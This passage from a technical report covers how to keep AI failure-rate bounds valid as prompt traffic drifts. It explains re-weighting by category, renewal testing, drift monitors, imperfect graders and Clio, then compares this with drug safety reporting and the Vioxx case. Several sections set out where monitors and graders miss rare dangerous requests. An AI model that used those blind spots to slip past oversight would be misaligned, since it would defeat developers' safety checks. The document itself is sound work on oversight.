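| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Information seeking | 1.7-fold in 12 months | 15 months |
| Claude.ai, 2025–26 | Personal use | 1.2-fold in 3 months | 11 months |
| Copilot, 2024 | Text generation | 1.9-fold in 6 months | 6 months |
| Claude API, 2025–26 | Automated sales and trading | At least 2-fold in 3 months | 3 months or less |
| OpenRouter, 2025 | Programming | About 6.5-fold in 6 months | 2 months |

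The OpenRouter figure is the least certain because it depends on an assumption about how long programming prompts are. Launches and deadlines can change traffic within weeks or days, faster than anything in the table.

These times could be too long for a particular risk, because a narrow category can grow faster than the broad one that contains it. They could also be too short, because the rule allows for the possibility that every failure is in the category that grew most.

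The replays by Williams and colleagues allow a rough check, because they used two sets of prompts for GPT-5.4, about ten weeks apart. The most volatile of the 20 failure rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 between the two sets, and most differed by less. A doubling time of a few months therefore seems realistic for the most volatile kinds of failure and too pessimistic for the rest.

### A separate limit for each category

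A developer can do better by testing each category separately and combining the results according to current traffic. Write sᵢ for a category's current share and bᵢ for the upper limit on its failure rate. The limit on the overall rate is then

s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₘbₘ.

When the shares change, the developer only has to recalculate the sum. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends similar re-weighting for AI systems whose existing test cases don't match their expected use.

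Here is a hypothetical assistant with three categories.

| Category | Share of requests | Limit on failure rate | Contribution per 100,000 requests | Prompts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 300,000 |
| Coding | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 30,000 |
| Questions about medicines | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 3,000 |

The overall limit is 2.8 in 100,000. Suppose the developer has promised to stay below 5 in 100,000, and the share of traffic made up of questions about medicines rises by one percentage point a quarter while the share of everyday questions falls by the same amount. Each point adds 0.01 × (0.001 − 0.00001), or about 1 in 100,000, to the limit. The limit is 2.2 in 100,000 below the promised level, so it will reach that level after about 2.2 quarters, or just under seven months.

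By then, questions about medicines make up 3.2% of traffic. Without separate limits, the M-fold rule would multiply the original 2.8 by 3.2, giving 9 in 100,000.

The usual way to make all three limits hold together with 95% confidence is to divide the 5% chance of error by three, which gives each limit 98.3% confidence. This raises the 3 in the rule of three to 4.1. With the same number of prompts, the overall limit then starts at 3.8 in 100,000 and reaches the ceiling in under three months.

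The developer needs that correction to publish all three limits, or if some of the tests produced failures. But Bishop and Povyakalo show that the overall rate does not need it when every test was clean, and that even the plain sum is then too cautious. The sum assumes that all three categories are at their limits at once. A model that bad would pass each test only 5% of the time, and all three only once in 8,000 attempts.

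Their method divides each category's current share of traffic by its number of clean test prompts, takes the largest result and multiplies it by 3. The result is 3 in a million for everyday questions and for coding. For medicines it is 0.01/3,000, or 3.3 in a million, so the overall bound is 1.0 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. The same tests now give a lifetime of a year, up from under seven months, because the bound reaches 5 in 100,000 only when questions about medicines reach 5% of traffic.

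The developer can recalculate this bound every month without any further correction, because all the monthly figures follow from one statement about the failure rates within the categories. Another 3,000 clean prompts about medicines would add less than 1% to the testing and keep the bound under the ceiling until that category reached 10% of traffic, after 27 months instead of 12.

Bishop and Povyakalo also warn against an older formula, which squares each share, divides the square by that share's number of prompts, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by 3. In their example, the formula gives about 2 failures in 1,000, but the true bound is 40 in 1,000. For the hypothetical assistant, it would give 1.1 in 100,000 after a year instead of 5, which would hide almost all of the growth in risk.

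### When re-weighting fails

All these calculations assume that the failure rate within each category stays the same. GPT-5.2's rate of sexual-content failures was 2.7 times as high on one period's prompts as on the previous period's. If questions about medicines became riskier by the same factor while each category's share of traffic stayed the same, their contribution would rise from 1.0 to 2.7 per 100,000. The summed limit would then rise from 2.8 to 4.5, but a developer who tracked only the shares would still report 2.8.

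Finer categories help somewhat. If the developer separates questions about drug interactions from questions about when to take a pill, it can see growth in the riskier group as a change in shares. But each new category needs its own test prompts, and 100 categories with a limit of 1 in 10,000 each would need 3 million prompts.

Re-weighting also can't make up for prompts that are missing from the test set. Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts from old public conversations were far less accurate for failures tied to agents, and about two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages. Giving more weight to the few long ones might help a little, but they still couldn't stand in for sessions with hundreds of tool calls.

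### How many prompts a renewal takes

If failure rates within categories have stayed the same, the old test results are still valid, and the developer only has to test more prompts in the categories whose share of traffic has grown. In the example, the developer would need to test 3,000 more prompts about medicines without a failure for each percentage point their share has grown, to keep the joint bound at its original 1.0 in 100,000.

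*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes this kind of top-up for software in general. The tester monitors how people use the system and updates the risk estimate as use changes. The tester can then run as many tests as it takes to hold the risk at a chosen level, though the testing may never end if use keeps changing. The tester can also run a fixed number of tests and accept whatever reduction in risk they bring, or combine the two strategies.

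If failure rates within the categories have changed, the old results no longer count, and the developer needs all 333,000 prompts again. Most of them are for everyday questions, because that category has the strictest limit. Fully retesting medicines alone takes only 3,000 prompts, so the developer can do it often.

These numbers assume that no prompt produces a failure, which is likely only if the model is much safer than the limit. If the true failure rate for medicines were 1 in 2,000, half the limit, a test of 3,000 prompts would produce no failures only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* considers a true rate of about half the limit and allows for some failures. Its formula gives a test size of roughly 7.7 divided by the limit, so the developer would need about 7,700 prompts for medicines and would have close to an even chance of passing. For everyday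 questions, the developer would need about 770,000 prompts.

A developer should therefore have some idea of the true rates before choosing the limits. If a category's limit is only slightly above its true rate, renewal will take a lot of testing and will often fail even when nothing has changed.

### Uses that no test covered

An untested use can add its full share of traffic to the bound, so a use that makes up 0.1% of requests can add 100 failures per 100,000 requests. In the example, that would raise the summed limit from 2.8 to about 103 per 100,000, even though the other 99.9% of traffic hasn't changed.

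A small test removes most of this. If the model handles 300 prompts from the new use without a failure, then by the rule of three the failure rate on that use is at most 1 in 100, and the use contributes at most 1 in 100,000 to the total. In general, to keep a new use with share s from contributing more than c, the developer needs to test 3s/c prompts from it and see no failures. Testing the first few hundred prompts from a new use tightens the bound far more than testing another few hundred everyday questions.

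It is hard to know what to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed, during limited use inside the company, in ways the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. Staff found the failures in this new use before the public did only because the company had limited the first trial to its own employees.

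### Failure rates and failure counts

A bound on the failure rate doesn't limit the number of failures. If traffic grows tenfold and the rate stays constant, there are ten times as many failures, but the announced bound still holds.

For ChatGPT, growth in traffic mattered more than the change in topics. Messages increased almost sixfold in the year to June 2025. At that pace, the number of failures doubles in a little under five months, even if what people ask stays the same. The worst-case bound based on topics took 15 months to double. A developer who has promised to cap the number of serious failures would have to lower the failure rate as fast as traffic grows.

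Growth also exposes failures that are too rare for any affordable test to find. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to catch a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that failure would occur about ten times a day.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from smaller tests. They estimate the chance that each test query produces a particular bad behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. A larger sample is likely to include a riskier query, and they found that the highest chance rises predictably with sample size. Their forecasts cover up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. These forecasts help a developer anticipate the effects of growing traffic, but not of drift.

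### How long models stay in service

A bound only has to last until the company replaces the model. The table shows how long some recent models were, or will be, available.

| Model and product | Released | Withdrawn | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat, API | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, API | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
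| Claude Sonnet 4.5, API | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5, API | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| GPT-4o, API | May 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 32 |

The Claude retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. It doesn't list release dates, so the ones here are the dates in the models' names, which are approximate. The release and retirement dates for OpenAI's API come from endoflife.date, a site that volunteers can edit, though OpenAI confirms the planned shutdowns of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The ChatGPT date comes from OpenAI (2026), which announced that OpenAI would remove GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February and leave the API unchanged.

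GPT-5 was in ChatGPT for six months, well short of the 15 months that the worst-case bound took to double on 2024–25 topics. If drift continued at that pace, a bound calculated at release would have risen by about a third before OpenAI withdrew the model. For anyone relying on that bound, this rise would have been a smaller risk than the narrow categories that don't show up in topic-level data.

The API is a harder case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for 14 months, but the shares of Claude's API traffic from automated sales and trading at least doubled in three months. If Sonnet 4.5's own traffic changed in the same way, its original bound could have doubled in less than a quarter of the time the model was available. GPT-4o was available in the API for 32 months, which is longer than any doubling time in the earlier table.

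When a developer replaces a model, it gets up-to-date evidence only if it tests the new model on new prompts. Anthropic's earliest possible retirement dates appear to fall exactly a year after each model's release, which implies that it released a new Opus model every six to ten weeks between February and September 2026. If it tested them all on one set of prompts from January, the evidence for the last model would have been almost eight months old at release.

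Testing on recent prompts still requires choosing how far back to sample. For their forecasts, Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period, because it covers more situations and is less sensitive to the season. They later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. The typical failure rate had varied more within one model's time in service than between models, but the rates that varied most had varied more between models. Retesting on new traffic and retesting each new model therefore can't replace each other.

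Frequent releases also leave more models to test. By early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models, each with its own customers and task mix. Renewing the example's three limits for all of them would take more than 5 million replies.

Retiring one model changes the traffic of another. Claude Opus 4.5 will leave Anthropic's API on January 22, 2027, and the company recommends Opus 5.5, which came out around September 2026, as the replacement. Some customers who switch will have programs that have sent similar requests for a year, and those requests may have been rare in Opus 5.5's early traffic. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice of a retirement, which leaves time to test the new model on a sample of the old model's requests, with customers' permission. If the incoming requests will make up 10% of the new model's traffic, testing 30,000 of them without a failure would limit their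 contribution to the overall failure rate to 1 in 100,000.

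## Detecting a change in incoming prompts

A developer who retires a model knows when its customers will move to another one, but most changes in traffic come without notice. A drift monitor compares recent prompts with those used to calculate the current failure-rate bound and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set threshold. The threshold is hard to choose because a popular assistant's traffic changes measurably almost every week, and most of the changes don't affect safety.

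### How a monitor works

Microsoft runs a drift monitor on the AI assistant in its office software, where privacy rules stop developers from reading what people ask. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*. Software labels each interaction on 21 traits, including the user's intent, the subject and the tone. A language model assigns 17 of the labels, and the rest come from simple measurements such as word count. Only the labels leave the protected system. The software counts them every day, and the developers compare the counts with those for their test prompts.

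A monitor compares new prompts with a reference sample, which for a failure-rate bound should be the traffic that the test represented. Comparing each week only with the week before would miss slow drift. For example, the share of Copilot's traffic devoted to looking up facts fell by about half a percentage point per week in 2024, and by 13 points in six months. An alarm set at one point per week would never have gone off. A second reference sample, from the same week a year earlier, helps identify seasonal changes.

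The monitor also has to turn prompts into numbers. Category counts are easy to interpret, but they miss changes within a category. The alternative is an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Embeddings can reveal changes that nobody made a category for, though it may be hard to tell what the change is. The developer must keep using the same embedding model, because a new version could shift every prompt's numbers at once. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines the same weakness in safety classifiers built on embeddings. These classifiers typically rely on the embeddings staying almost unchanged when the model is updated.

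Next comes a measure of distance. For each trait, Levit and colleagues take the label shares in live traffic, P, and in the test set, O, and compare both with their average, M. The *Jensen–Shannon distance* is

d = √{[KL(P‖M) + KL(O‖M)] / (2 ln 2)}, where KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ).

The distance is 0 if each label has the same share in both sets and 1 if the sets have no labels in common. To make the distance easier to interpret, the researchers randomly shuffle the test set's shares among the labels many times and calculate the average resulting distance. The final score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than a random shuffle.

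An old, hand-written test set for creating Excel files scored 0.284. A new set, which a language model wrote to match a week of label counts, scored 0.917. The assistant's average accuracy grade was 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the new one, so the old set probably made the product look better than it was. The old set's low score doesn't prove that traffic had drifted, because the set was written to cover the product's functions, not to match how often people used them.

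### Testing whether two samples differ

Even two samples from the same traffic will differ a little by chance, so the developer needs a statistical test. The simplest one compares a category's share in two windows of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from share p to share q, at the usual 5% significance level, each window needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

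prompts. For a category that grows from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, that is about 23,500 prompts per window, of which around 24 would belong to the category in the earlier window and 47 in the later one. Detecting growth from 0.1% to 0.15% takes about 78,000. A developer who tests 20 categories this way should expect one false alarm per comparison even if nothing has changed, so each category needs a stricter threshold.

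Other tests don't need categories. One is to train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, using half of each sample, and then try it on the other half. If it does better than guessing, the two samples differ. Another test uses a *kernel*, a function that gives each pair of prompts a similarity score based on their embeddings. The squared kernel distance, known as maximum mean discrepancy, is

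average similarity of two old prompts + average similarity of two new prompts − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new prompt.

If the traffic hasn't changed, old prompts resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. To see how large the result can get by chance, the developer repeatedly mixes the two samples, splits them at random and recalculates it.

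*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on images altered in various ways. The classifier detected 21% of the changes with 100 new images, 51% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000. The best method ran a separate test on each output of an existing image-recognition model, with a correction for the number of tests, and detected 47%, 70% and 79% at the same sample sizes. With 1,000 images, this method detected 84% of changes that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of them.

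Real prompts can change a lot over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared samples of 1,000 English prompts from WildChat using MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 for similar sets of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples scored 0.96 on average, while samples from different periods between April 2023 and May 2024 scored 0.54. A thousand prompts are therefore enough to detect a broad change like this one, but far too few to detect a category growing from 0.1% to 0.2% of prompts.

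### Harmless and harmful changes

With very large samples, the test has the opposite problem and detects even tiny changes. If each window has a million prompts, it can detect a category's share moving from 30% to 30.2%. Personal use of Claude differs by about 15 percentage points between weekdays and weekends, so a service with millions of prompts a day would find a statistically significant difference in almost every window.

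A statistically significant difference can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images were supposedly split at random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a billion, but it had no practical effect on an image classifier's accuracy.

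The size of a difference is also a poor guide to its harm. Seegmiller and Preum trained small models on one set of WildChat prompts and compared them with models trained on prompts like those in the test. Models trained on earlier prompts lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on a different group of users, such as light users instead of heavy ones, lost 87% and won 2%. Yet prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike (0.61 on MAUVE) than prompts from different periods, so a developer relying on MAUVE alone would have ranked the two changes in the wrong order. Part of the gap in results comes from the study's design, because both models in the comparison over time were trained on prompts from some of the same early months. The study also measured the quality of answers, not safety.

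It is better to set the alarm on the predicted change in the failure rate. The three-category assistant from the previous section has a bound of 1.0 in 100,000, based on clean results from 300,000 everyday prompts, 30,000 about coding and 3,000 about medicines. If coding gains five percentage points of traffic from everyday questions, re-weighting the results raises the bound to 1.4 in 100,000. If medicines gain only half a point, the bound rises to 1.5. For an alarm based on total variation distance, the coding change would be ten times as large as the medicines change.

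The developer has promised to stay below 5 in 100,000, so an alarm at 4 in 100,000 would leave some time for new tests. The bound reaches that level when prompts about medicines make up 4% of traffic, and a random sample of 10,000 labelled prompts can measure that share to within about 0.4 percentage points. A larger sample would make more differences statistically significant, but it would not make it much easier to decide whether to raise the alarm.

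### Checking every day

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the developer runs it once. If someone runs it on fresh prompts every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, even if nothing changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a test that people can check as often as they like. It follows the model's failures and ignores changes in traffic that don't increase them. Write U for an upper limit on the old failure rate, ε for the increase the developer will tolerate, and Lₜ for a lower limit on the current rate after t requests. The alarm goes off when

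Lₜ > U + ε.

The researchers calculate Lₜ so that it holds at every t simultaneously, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In one experiment, they distorted handwritten digits in several ways. Only the sideways shift consistently caused a large drop in the classifier's accuracy, though it looks like the mildest distortion to a person.

Their test requires knowing which answers were wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones and adjusts the threshold to control false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tracks the average risk since monitoring began. When failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000, any method that counts them needs hundreds of thousands of graded replies to confirm that the failure rate has doubled,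 so monitoring the prompts may give an earlier warning.

*Conformal test martingales* allow the same continuous checking for prompts. The monitor gives each prompt a score, such as its length or a safety filter's estimate of its risk, and ranks the score against the reference sample on a scale from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, the average rank is 0.5. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the ranks have moved. With a stake of η and a rank of p, each prompt multiplies the gambler's money by

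1 + η(p − ½).

At η = 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and a rank of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. The monitor raises an alarm if the gambler reaches $20. If traffic hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. If the average rank moves to 0.6, a gambler with the best stake reaches $20 in roughly 50 prompts.

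The standard version ranks each prompt against all the earlier ones, so after a change the new prompts gradually join the comparison group and start to look normal. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a version with a fixed reference sample, in which a small fee is deducted at each bet to cover the sample's own error. Over a long quiet period these fees use up the gambler's money, which slows detection. They therefore divide the dollar among many gamblers who start at different times, so that one who starts just after the change has lost nothing to fees. After 8,000 normal images, the new method typically needed 51 corrupted images to raise an alarm, while the older one needed 245. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also keeps the reference fixed, but calculates the exact probability of each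 possible next rank from the ranks so far.

These guarantees hold only if normal traffic is stable, so a monitor that starts on a Wednesday could raise an alarm on Saturday just because it is the weekend. Using a reference sample from the same day of the week would help. A developer may also not need such a strict guarantee. If investigating a false alarm takes only an afternoon, it is reasonable to accept one every few months in exchange for faster detection. The much older CUSUM method keeps a running total of how far recent values exceed their normal level, and controls the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) applies CUSUM to a language model that makes decisions, alongside tests on windows of recent outputs, and uses simulations to set each alarm so that it goes off in at most 5% of unchanged streams.

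### Counting failures with an imperfect grader

The developer can also skip the prompts and have a grader estimate the failure rate directly. This covers within-category change, but small grading errors can overwhelm a rare failure. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the problem at Pinterest, where a language model checks a daily sample of posts. If the true rate is θ, and the grader catches a fraction r of violations and wrongly flags a fraction f of acceptable items, the measured rate is

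m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 replies, and its grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1 acceptable reply in 1,000. Out of 100,000 replies, it will flag about 109, of which 9 are failures. If the true failure rate doubles, the number of flags rises to 118, an increase of 8%. Detecting that increase reliably takes about 2.2 million replies from each period, compared with 235,000 for a perfect grader. A change in traffic can also affect the grader itself. If people start asking about a subject it grades less accurately, and it wrongly flags 1.5 acceptable replies in 1,000, the number of flags rises by 46% even if the failure rate is still 1 in 10,000.

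The *Rogan–Gladen* correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language-model graders, solves the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (m − f)/(r − f).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because r − f is then small. Even with a good grader, the result is very sensitive to f when failures are rare. In the example, a developer who thought f was 0.9 in 1,000 when it was actually 1 in 1,000 would calculate a failure rate of 2.1 in 10,000, more than twice the true rate.

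Having people review all 109 flagged replies is simpler and removes most of the false ones. But people disagree too. OpenAI reports that clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. When an alarm goes off at Pinterest, the team runs the grader again on the same posts and sends the positives that most influence the estimate to experts before accepting that the rate has risen.

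Reviewing flagged replies can't recover the failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a language-model grader that caught only about 20% of failure patterns in agents that handle transactions, and concludes that a flagged rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. If such a grader flags none of 30,000 replies, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 5 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. Even that bound depends on the 20% figure being right for the kind of failure in question.

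### Finding uses that no category covers

A list of categories can't reveal a use that nobody thought to put on it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to look for such uses. Like the method behind the Anthropic Economic Index, it groups similar conversations and labels the groups. It converts a summary of each conversation into an embedding, and the k-means algorithm places each embedding in the group with the nearest centre. The groups form a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to a particular kind of spam.

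Clio put 94% of almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics in the right broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic has used Clio at product launches and before major world events, when unexpected uses are most likely. It has also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines. No single conversation would have revealed that the accounts were working together.

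The 94% measures how well Clio sorts common topics, not how often it finds rare ones. In a run of 100,000 conversations, a use that makes up 1 in 1,000 appears 100 times, which may be enough to form its own group, but a use that makes up 1 in 100,000 appears only once. Clio also drops very small groups, so it would hide a dangerous new use that only a handful of people had discovered.

A developer can also use a classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones to find the prompts it most confidently labels as new. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the model's accuracy on those examples to judge whether a change is harmful. A developer could grade a few hundred replies to such prompts before paying for a full test. The result would show where to look, but it would not estimate the overall failure rate, because the prompts were chosen for being unlike the old ones.

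### Requests too rare to affect the statistics

The methods above largely miss changes in the most dangerous requests, because there are too few of these requests to affect statistics about traffic as a whole. When a category doubles from 10% to 20% of traffic, the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.12, but when one doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, it is only 0.01. In the betting method, the smaller change would raise the average rank by only 0.0005, even if all the extra requests had the highest possible rank. With 1,000 reference prompts and the simplest way of setting the fee at 95% confidence, the fee outweighs any rise below about 0.04.

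The developer can detect a change in dangerous requests with far fewer prompts by sampling risky prompts more heavily. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a safety filter gives a high risk score to 1% of all traffic, including 80% of the dangerous requests. A random sample of 10,000 prompts contains about one dangerous request. If half the sample comes from the high-risk 1%, it contains about 40. Detecting a doubling of dangerous requests within the high-risk group takes about 2,900 prompts per window, instead of 235,000 from all traffic. Dobi and colleagues used a similar method at Pinterest and found 6 to 11 times as many violations with the same number of labels.

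To estimate the overall rate, the developer must weight each prompt to undo the uneven sampling. In this example, one dangerous request in the low-risk half would add more than twice as much to the estimate as the 40 in the high-risk half combined. The high-risk group is therefore better for noticing a change than for calculating a new bound. It also can't reveal a new kind of dangerous request that the filter doesn't recognise.

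Monitoring smaller streams of traffic also helps, because a change too small to notice among a billion requests may be obvious in one customer's. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) covers attempts to copy a model by sending it many requests. Each request looks ordinary, so the detector compares a window of requests with normal traffic. No drift monitor will help with a single catastrophic request, so for those the developer has to rely on safeguards that check every request.

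### What to do after an alarm

The response should depend on what has changed and how far the bound has moved. The numbers in the table are for the three-category assistant.

| What the developer finds | Response | New prompts to test |
|---|---|---|
| Shares have moved, but the bound is still below 4 in 100,000 | Re-weight the old results | None |
| Growth in medicines has pushed the bound to 4 in 100,000 | Test more prompts about medicines | 3,000 for each percentage point of growth |
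| Medicine questions have become riskier | Retest that category from scratch | 3,000 |
| Failure rates have changed in several categories | Retest everything | 333,000 |
| A new use could cause severe or irreversible harm | Restrict the feature, then test the new use | 300 or more |

Before any of these steps, the developer should check that the alarm wasn't caused by a new version of the classifier, a public holiday or one large customer. Re-weighting takes minutes, so the developer can do it every week, even when there is no alarm. The developer should also regularly grade a small sample from each category to check that the failure rates used in the calculation are still accurate.

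For a full retest, a random sample of current prompts is best. If privacy rules forbid that, the developer can generate prompts from label counts, as Levit and colleagues did. Their method tracks which labels occur together, so it rarely produces unlikely combinations such as a legal document in a casual tone. Another language model distinguished the generated prompts from real requests with only 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the generated prompts match real traffic only on the 21 traits, and a rare failure may depend on something else, such as a typing error or a detail in an attached file. A bound based on generated prompts needs the extra assumption that such details don't matter.

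Restricting a feature is the only response that reduces harm before the test results arrive, but it takes the feature away from people who use it safely. If a new use is mostly harmless, such as designing birthday cards, the developer can leave the feature available while testing 300 prompts. If an agent has started to make payments, requiring a person's approval for each payment until the tests are done makes more sense.

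## Renewing safety evidence for medicines and medical devices

Once a medicine is on sale, regulators require its maker to review the evidence on its harms at fixed intervals, even if no new problem has appeared, and to report some harms within days. Makers of medical devices have similar duties. Regulators impose these duties because the people studied before approval are few and unusual, much like the prompts in a pre-release test.

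### What trials miss

ICH E1, a guideline that regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan agreed on in the 1990s, suggests how many people should take a drug before approval if patients will use it for a long time and their illness isn't life-threatening. The last column gives the rule-of-three upper limit on the rate of a harm that none of those people suffers.

| Length of treatment | People | Upper limit on the harm |
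|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| One year | 100 | 1 in 33 |

If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,500 people has an 86% chance of producing no cases. If 5 million people then took the drug, about 500 would suffer liver failure.

The patients also change. Trials often leave out pregnant women, people with failing kidneys and people who take many other medicines, but doctors may prescribe the medicine to all of them after approval. Suppose a side effect affects 1 in 10,000 patients with healthy kidneys and 1 in 500 with kidney disease. If kidney patients make up 1% of the trial and 15% of later users, the overall rate rises from 1.2 to 3.9 in 10,000 entirely because of mix shift, since the risk within each group stays the same.

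### Europe's schedule

In the EU, companies submit periodic safety update reports. The European Medicines Agency's guide *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* describes them as evaluations of a medicine's risks and benefits at set times after approval, using both new and earlier evidence. The company also has to give its sales figures and estimate how many people have taken the medicine.

*Pharmacovigilance*, the part of the EU's medicines directive that deals with safety after approval, sets the default intervals for safety reports. Reports are due every six months until the medicine goes on sale and for two years afterwards, then once a year for two years, and every three years after that. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Safety updates* explains that a European list of dates for each active substance overrides these intervals. Regulators can therefore ask for more frequent reports on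 a substance that worries them, and assess all the products that contain it together.

The EU is about to lengthen the default intervals. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the reform appeared in the EU's Official Journal on December 3, 2026, and that most of it will apply from December 2028. The Council of the EU's February 2026 compromise text sets the default at one report a year for five years, then one every three years for six years, then one every five years.

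American companies report much more often. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a rule in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires reports every quarter for three years after approval and every year after that. The table counts the reports due under each default schedule, including the one Europe used in the 1990s, described in an older guideline on the EMA website.

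| Schedule | First 2 years | First 5 years | First 10 years | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 1990s | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 years |
| EU, current | 4 | 6 | 8 | 3 years |
| EU, reform | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 years |
| US | 8 | 14 | 19 | 1 year |

The reform halves the number of reports in the first two years, when regulators know least about a medicine's users. Lawmakers may have accepted this because regulators also monitor Eudravigilance, a shared European database of individual cases, so they can learn of a new risk without waiting for a periodic report.

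The reform also ends routine renewal of approvals. Until now, an approval expired after five years unless the company applied to renew it, which led to a new review of the medicine's risks and benefits. Most approvals became permanent after one renewal. Under the new law, approvals will have no time limit by default, though the EMA's scientific committees can still require a renewal on safety grounds. The agency calls routine renewals an unnecessary administrative burden. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, lists the change among measures to make EU regulation more competitive, so the change isn't evidence that old safety data stay valid for longer.

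Even a report that arrives on time takes months to assess. Under the Council's text, the assessor has 60 days to write an assessment, the company and national regulators have 30 days to comment, and the assessor has another 15 days to revise it. A committee then considers it at its next meeting. By then, a fast-growing use of a language model, such as automated trading through Claude's API, could have doubled its share of traffic. In an emergency, a country can suspend a medicine's approval immediately and must tell the other countries by the next working day.

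### Harms that companies must report quickly

US drug companies have 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any harm that is serious and unexpected. Serious harms include death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. A harm is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it or lists only a milder form. For instance, if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected.

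The European rule is broader. A 2025 negotiating text from the Council of the EU keeps the duty to report every serious suspected reaction within 15 days, whether or not the label lists it, and allows 90 days for milder reactions within the EU. Companies must also record reactions in people who took the medicine for a purpose regulators hadn't approved. Such unapproved use is the closest medical equivalent to a use that no test covered.

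The American trigger covers new kinds of harm but not increases in known ones. If a reaction on the label becomes three times as frequent, each case still counts as "expected" and can wait for the next periodic report. The FDA once required quick reports of such increases, but dropped the requirement in 1997 because the reports had done little to reveal problems in time. For a language model, an increase in a known kind of failure is enough to invalidate a bound on the failure rate, so a developer would need a trigger for rates as well as for new kinds of failure.

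### Rofecoxib

The history of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how a serious risk can go undetected despite frequent scheduled reports. The FDA approved it in May 1999, after about 5,000 people had taken it in trials.

The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck ran it to see whether rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems than an older painkiller, naproxen. Rofecoxib did cause fewer, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts. The company had these results by March 2000, but the drug's label did not mention the heart risk until April 2002.

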